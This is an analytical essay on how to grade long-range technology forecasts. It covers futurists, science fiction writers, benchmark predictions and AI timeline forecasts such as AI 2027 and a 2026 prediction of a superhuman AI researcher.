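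Luu's 7% therefore looks less extreme when compared with the volunteers' 12% for clear hits in 2019 than with their 24%. His list also included claims for 2009, which the volunteers graded more generously, so some of the remaining gap probably comes from the combined entries and from Luu's standards.

### How hard were the claims?

The highest score in Luu's survey belongs to the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning 23 bets out of 23. If every bet had been a coin toss, the chance of this would have been about one in eight million. But Caplan mostly waits for people to make rash claims and then bets against them. He was once confident enough to offer odds of 100 to 1. He also had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and he won by a month. His record is good evidence that he recognises bad bets, but it doesn't suggest that he could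 describe the world of 2050, because his method will almost never lead him to predict a big change before it is likely.

Kurzweil's admirers argue the opposite, that a low hit rate is respectable for someone who makes such bold predictions. Luu replies that most of Kurzweil's hits were not bold. They included predictions that there would be no worldwide economic collapse and that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019. As far as Luu could find, implant rates had kept growing slowly.

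Luu illustrates the point with two imaginary forecasters who each make 40 boring predictions and get 7 right. One of them also makes 22 wild predictions, all wrong, which lowers that forecaster's hit rate from 17.5% to 11%. Luu doesn't think the wildness of the misses excuses the lower rate. A grader can allow for difficulty by reporting separate hit rates for easy and hard claims, so that forecasters get credit for boldness only when their bold claims come true.

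Arb's ratings make this possible. Karnofsky treats a prediction as difficult if Arb rated it 4 or 5, and subtracting the figures for these predictions from the totals gives the figures for the easier ones. All of these figures leave out the middle category.

| Author | Difficult predictions | Easier predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 10 of 21 (48%) | 13 of 31 (42%) |
| Clarke | 14 of 24 (58%) | 115 of 253 (45%) |
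| Heinlein | 1 of 17 (6%) | 18 of 43 (42%) |

Only Heinlein's harder predictions came true less often than his easier ones, though we would expect this of all three writers. The numbers are small, and Asimov and Clarke may have thought most carefully about their unusual ideas. The scorers' knowledge of what happened may also have affected their difficulty ratings. The label for level 5 makes this more likely, because it is hard to call a prediction "prescient" if it turned out to be false. But the scorers rated 16 of Heinlein's wrong predictions as difficult, so their ratings can't have depended only on whether a prediction came true.

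Hindsight can also make a bold prediction look ordinary. Gavin Leech, who worked on the project at Arb, recalls that he very often smirked at a claim and then realised it was true under a different name. He thinks ideas go from ludicrous to commonplace all the time without anyone noticing. In 1964, Asimov predicted that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. This may not seem daring now, but Karnofsky thinks it would have been impressive even in 2004.

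People using the same scale can disagree about how difficult a prediction was. Clarke predicted in 1964 that, perhaps within fifty years, satellites would let a person do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Arb first rated this as difficult and later lowered the rating to 3. Karnofsky disagreed with the change, which removed the prediction from his strictest category, difficult claims about technology with a definite date. Of the few claims left in that category, Asimov got 5 of 6 right, Clarke 6 of 11 and Heinlein 0 of 1. Asimov's 83% is impressive but uncertain, because with only six claims the 95% interval runs from about 36% to nearly 100%.

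### Baselines

A baseline would measure difficulty without relying on anyone's hindsight. Muehlhauser suggests using either a poll of broadly educated people, taken when the forecasts were made, or a straight-line extension of the existing trend. Suppose a forecaster gets 45 of 100 claims right. If people polled at the time gave those claims an average probability of 20%, they expected about 20 to come true, and the forecaster foresaw much that they didn't. If their average was 60%, they expected about 60, and the forecaster chose claims badly.

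Nobody ran such polls for most old books, but a grader can often reconstruct the trend. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and predicted that within ten years the annual rise would exceed a full year. According to Luu, the actual rate at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Extending either trend in a straight line would have produced a much more accurate forecast than Kurzweil's.

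The best-known academic retrospective, Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), has no baseline. Albright assembled a panel of eight experts, who graded 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* had called very likely by 2000. Grades ran from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% met that standard. It was fairly strict, since a forecast failed if seven experts gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3 ("not yet"), for an average of 2.125.

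Albright found large differences between fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 45% overall. Kahn and Wiener may have understood computers better than medicine or defence, but computing may also have been easier to predict. We can't separate these explanations without a baseline.

Kahn and Wiener did leave some clues about their confidence. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, notes that they said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 less likely innovations, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the first list was more likely than everything on the second, they must have given each of the 100 forecasts on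 the first list a probability above 83%. Only 45% were correct, so they were far too confident. This conclusion doesn't require a baseline, because it compares their results with their own expectations.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect a development too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, but the reason was not clear from the data.

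Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which set out to check at least 400 of them and test whether accuracy varied with method, time frame or subject. He found its results difficult to learn from. He also had trouble learning from Kott and Perconti's *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), which assessed predictions from the 1990s about weapons and other systems expected by 2020. That study came out more than a year before 2020, so some of its verdicts may have been premature. Karnofsky cites overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% from two other retrospectives, and says they are hard to interpret without a sense of how difficult the predictions were.

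Fye et al. and Mullins each compared the forecasts they graded with a null model, which estimates how well random guesses would have done. Muehlhauser didn't find either model convincing. The chance of a lucky guess is clear when a question has a fixed set of answers, but long-range forecasts rarely do. A prediction that humans will be able to hibernate by 2000 has two possible outcomes, but that doesn't give it a 50% chance of coming true.

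The fixed answers in Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project avoided this problem. The experts gave probabilities on questions looking 1 to 25 years ahead. When Tetlock published the main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Tetlock and colleagues published further evidence on the long-range forecasts in 2023. People sometimes cite the 2005 results as showing that expert accuracy declines toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser confirmed that accuracy declined but found the drop smaller than he had assumed.

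Chance can also be too easy a baseline. On Tetlock's three-way question about a country's borders, a random guesser would be right a third of the time. Because borders seldom move, someone who always answered "stay the same" would do far better without knowing anything about the country. An expert's record on such questions is impressive only if it beats that strategy.

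## How far old track records bear on AI forecasts

Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. People often dismissed the idea without disputing any particular part of it, because they doubted anyone could say much about the distant future. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, leaving aside those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky hoped the records of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would answer that question.

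His reply, in 2022, has four steps:

1. The three writers predicted casually, with no probabilities and little argument, and as a group they did "fine".
2. People who forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, work much harder at it. They have surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, reports that took Open Philanthropy's staff thousands of hours, and training in stating probabilities.
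3. Harder work should produce better forecasts, so these forecasts deserve more trust than the writers' did.
4. Even someone who can't tell whether AI forecasts are as good as Asimov's or as bad as Heinlein's should take them seriously.

For the last step, suppose the two possibilities are equally likely. Asimov got 48% of his difficult predictions right and Heinlein got 6%, which averages to 27%, and a 27% chance of such an upheaval would be worth preparing for. But a hit rate is an average over everything a writer chose to predict, and it may not apply to one extreme claim. A reader of Karnofsky's essay objected that machines taking over scientific research is a much wilder idea than the essay's examples. If the chance is nearer Heinlein's 6%, people may still want to prepare, but only because so much is at stake, and the old records add little to that argument.

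### Rounding up and guessing

Luu thinks Karnofsky overstated the accuracy of the old predictions by leaving out Arb's near misses and counting "weakly true" verdicts on Kurzweil as hits. Stricter counting makes a large difference for Kurzweil. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to the survey, recounts the verdicts on Kurzweil's claims about 2019, excluding nine graders who had skipped many of them. The mean verdict rounds to "true" for three claims, the median is "true" for six, and the most common verdict is "true" for 14. These counts amount to between 3% and 13% of the claims, whereas 24% of the verdicts were at least weakly true. Stricter counting lowers the three writers' scores by only 4 to 9 points.

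The vagueness of the old predictions is a bigger problem for Karnofsky. Arb itself noted that almost none of them specified which technology would pass which measure by which year. A writer can be right about half the time with such vague claims and still be bad at predicting when a specific invention will arrive.

Luu also doubts that stating probabilities helps when they come from a guess. His example is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy, which estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. Karnofsky summarised its results as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The 80% figure depends on how much cheaper computing becomes. The model gives 34% with no improvement in hardware and 88% with unlimited free computation. Luu says that someone without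 deep expertise in semiconductors picked the assumed improvement without any basis.

A commenter on *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, who disclosed being married to Cotra, showed that Luu had misread part of the model, and Luu corrected the post. Raising the probability from 34% to 52% takes roughly a thousandfold improvement in computing, and reaching 78% takes another ten-thousandfold, so each tenfold improvement adds only about six percentage points. The commenter thought the result depended mostly on a very broad range of assumptions about how much training the AI would need. This weakens the example, but that range is also a judgement, and a stated probability is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, so the general criticism stands.

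Another reader guessed that the extra work makes AI forecasts slightly worse than the science fiction writers', because people who write serious reports want to look respectable. The reader's example was an Open Philanthropy write-up on nanotechnology that opens with an official US government definition but then, the reader thought, reasons from a looser everyday one. Someone else replied that science fiction writers are biased too, towards being entertaining. Both biases are plausible, but neither reader had measured how much they affect accuracy.

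Karnofsky's two factual premises hold up against these objections. The writers weren't hopeless, and AI forecasters do put in more work. His inference that more work produces better forecasts is weaker, because the old records contain no careful long-range forecasts of AI to compare with the casual ones.

### What good predictors had in common

If we can't judge today's forecasters by their long-range results, we could look at their methods. In Luu's survey, the poor predictors tended to apply one big idea to every subject. Kurzweil's was accelerating growth, and Kaku's was quantum physics, which led him to predict that microprocessors would be obsolete by 2020 but fibre optics would survive. Pessimists did no better. Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

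The good predictors knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes. Microsoft's leaders foresaw in the 1990s that the web browser would become a platform more important than any operating system, and their memos criticised the company's earlier failures. When Luu scored Steve Yegge's predictions at 50%, Yegge thought people had graded him too generously.

Detailed knowledge also helps a forecaster work out what a trend will lead to. Patrick Dixon correctly expected phone lines to get cheaper, and he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but he still concluded that homes would have a huge number of phone lines by 2005.

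Luu picked these people from memory, but he defends choosing Yegge because Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, and was often right for the reasons he gave. That is a good answer to the objection that Luu picked someone on a lucky streak, but it doesn't apply to the Microsoft memos, which contain no dated predictions. Luu judged the memos on their overall vision but graded most of the futurists line by line, so the comparison favours Microsoft. Steve Ballmer is a counterexample from the same company, since he had access to information as good as his predecessors' but said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win significant market share.

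Luu reached his conclusions before reading most other work on the subject, and they largely agree with Tetlock's findings from much larger samples. Deep knowledge and a habit of self-criticism are probably good signs in a forecaster, but they don't show how much to trust a particular predicted date.

### Late or wrong

A prediction can be wrong about what will happen or only about when. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* contrasts two forecasts of unlikely events. In one, made in 1960, the event was expected in 2010 and happened in 2011. In the other, the event was expected in 1965 and still hasn't happened. Both are wrong under strict grading, although the first forecaster understood the future far better.

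A grader can measure how late a prediction was in years or as a multiple of the time predicted. A claim made in 1999 for 2009 that came true in 2019 would be ten years late and would have taken twice as long as predicted. For a 1999 claim about 2019, a ten-year delay implies 2029, while a doubling of the time implies 2039. A grader can't tell which pattern holds from claims with a single due date, and so would need to recheck both of Kurzweil's sets over the coming years. One reader of Karnofsky's essay had heard that many of the 2009 predictions were true by 2019 but didn't know whether anyone had checked carefully.

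Some verdicts on AI predictions are already out of date. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate between languages by the early 2000s. Luu marked this prediction wrong in 2022 and added that machine translation of calls still worked poorly. Phones now translate conversations well enough for everyday use, so Kurzweil was right about the technology but roughly two decades too early.

Giving credit for late predictions is fair only if the forecaster can still fail. Kurzweil's 2001 forecast of rapidly rising life expectancy was for 2011, ten years away, but by 2016 he was giving the date as 2029, 13 years away. Checking whether the time remaining is getting shorter is a useful test of any postponed forecast.

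Past forecasts of human-level AI have a poor track record. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study found that the most common prediction was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed. This was good evidence that nobody had a reliable method, but weaker evidence that human-level AI was far away, because people who always predict it in twenty years will eventually be about right, even after being wrong many times.

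### AI forecasts that have come due

Recent AI forecasts are easier to grade because many name a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and a date. In 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to come due. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

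| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four mistakes are related, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all of them. The forecasters weren't sceptical of all technology, though. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

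The tournament also offers a partial test of Karnofsky's inference. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters did far better than a sample of the educated public, so knowledge and effort seem to help. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The contrast with Luu's warning about extrapolation is mostly due to the time span, because errors in an assumed growth rate compound. If something doubles every 18 months and a forecaster assumes every 12, the forecast is about 1.6 times too high after two years and about 100 times too high after twenty.

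The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. We therefore can't settle arguments about the long run by looking at who did best on those questions.

Forecasters who follow AI closely have predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

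| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
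| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey respondents were close on three of the five benchmarks and too low on the other two. They did worse on the effects of AI outside the laboratory, underestimating revenue by almost half and overestimating public concern by a factor of about three. The survey had given them an outdated revenue figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure, growth of two to three times a year would have produced at most $19.2 billion. Respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

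In both of these projects, the organisers graded other people's answers to questions with fixed rules. Self-grading is common elsewhere. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a well-known sceptic, has reviewed his own forecasts every January since publishing them in 2018. Many say something will happen no earlier than a given year. Such a forecast can fail before that year but can't succeed until the year arrives, so a sceptic's record can look good for a long time just because most big changes haven't happened yet.

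In *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outsider grades *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay forecasting human-level AI by 2027. The grader rates three of its major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The grader also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to shift the standard later. But an "on track" rating is partly a forecast, so it shouldn't count as a hit.

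### The record of AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead author, had worked at OpenAI and already had a good reputation as a forecaster. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. That praise comes from a co-author of *AI 2027*, so it isn't independent.

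In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted. A later note on the same post raised the estimate to about 75% as of July 2026. Both figures measure lateness in the "took longer" sense. The scenario's 2027 events were due to start about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, so the events would start in late 2027 and run until mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

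The 65% depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined their results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, so they averaged by category and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. They had good reason to choose the less flattering method, because computing power is a weaker indicator of what AI can do than the other categories.

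Results for individual measures varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasters' model but only 0.66 times the pace of their published graph, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fairer grade for the public forecast because readers saw the graph, though 1.04 is the better test of the model.

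The weakest result was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. The AI Futures Project (2026) replied that uplift had risen during 2025, but from a lower start than it had estimated. It had made that estimate before a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but the published level was still wrong, and uplift is the measure that matters most to the scenario.

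### A forecast for 2027

In November 2026, the same group published a forecast that graders can judge in about a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define it roughly as the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could hire the world's best researchers instead. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

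Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the same calculation at the low end gives only about 1.2.

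The group's dates got later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates and "huge weaknesses" in the group's original method, which inferred the arrival of automated coding from the length of tasks that AI could complete. The METR report came three months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

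The group knows the field, publishes its errors and changes its methods, all of which Luu describes as signs of good forecasting. But its record also shows that its forecast dates can move by a year or more within months. One of its new estimates, a median of February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of the old model that match the 1.7 figure. Those runs were rare, and their other assumptions may be extreme too. The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

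Other forecasters accept part of the update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, is more doubtful. He thinks Anthropic's researchers probably also had more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He adds that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master fields where data are harder to collect.

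The 35–65% forecast will be easy to date, but we will learn little from grading it, because it covers the views of several people and one outcome can't show whether any of them was well calibrated. Someone who said 50% will get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The forecast contrasts more sharply with the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that human-level AI existed.

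If the superhuman researcher doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, graders will have to decide how late it can arrive and still count. Allowing ten extra years would move the deadline to the end of 2037, while doubling the time from the forecast would move it only to about February 2029. The shorter limit makes more sense for a forecast that looked 14 months ahead. Graders should also decide now what counts as a deliberate slowdown, because the forecast doesn't apply if one occurs.

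The definition of a superhuman researcher is also hard to test, since no company is likely to fire all its researchers to do so. Graders could instead ask researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to use AI. Tadepalli cites an OpenAI survey in which the median researcher would have given up 40% to use the latest AI rather than GPT-5.2, an older model. He calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, but in informal polls at Anthropic, reported speed-ups reached 12 times. A repeated survey that offered a choice between the latest AI and no AI would come closer to the forecast's definition. The answers would have to approach 100% of headcount before a grader could call the forecast correct.
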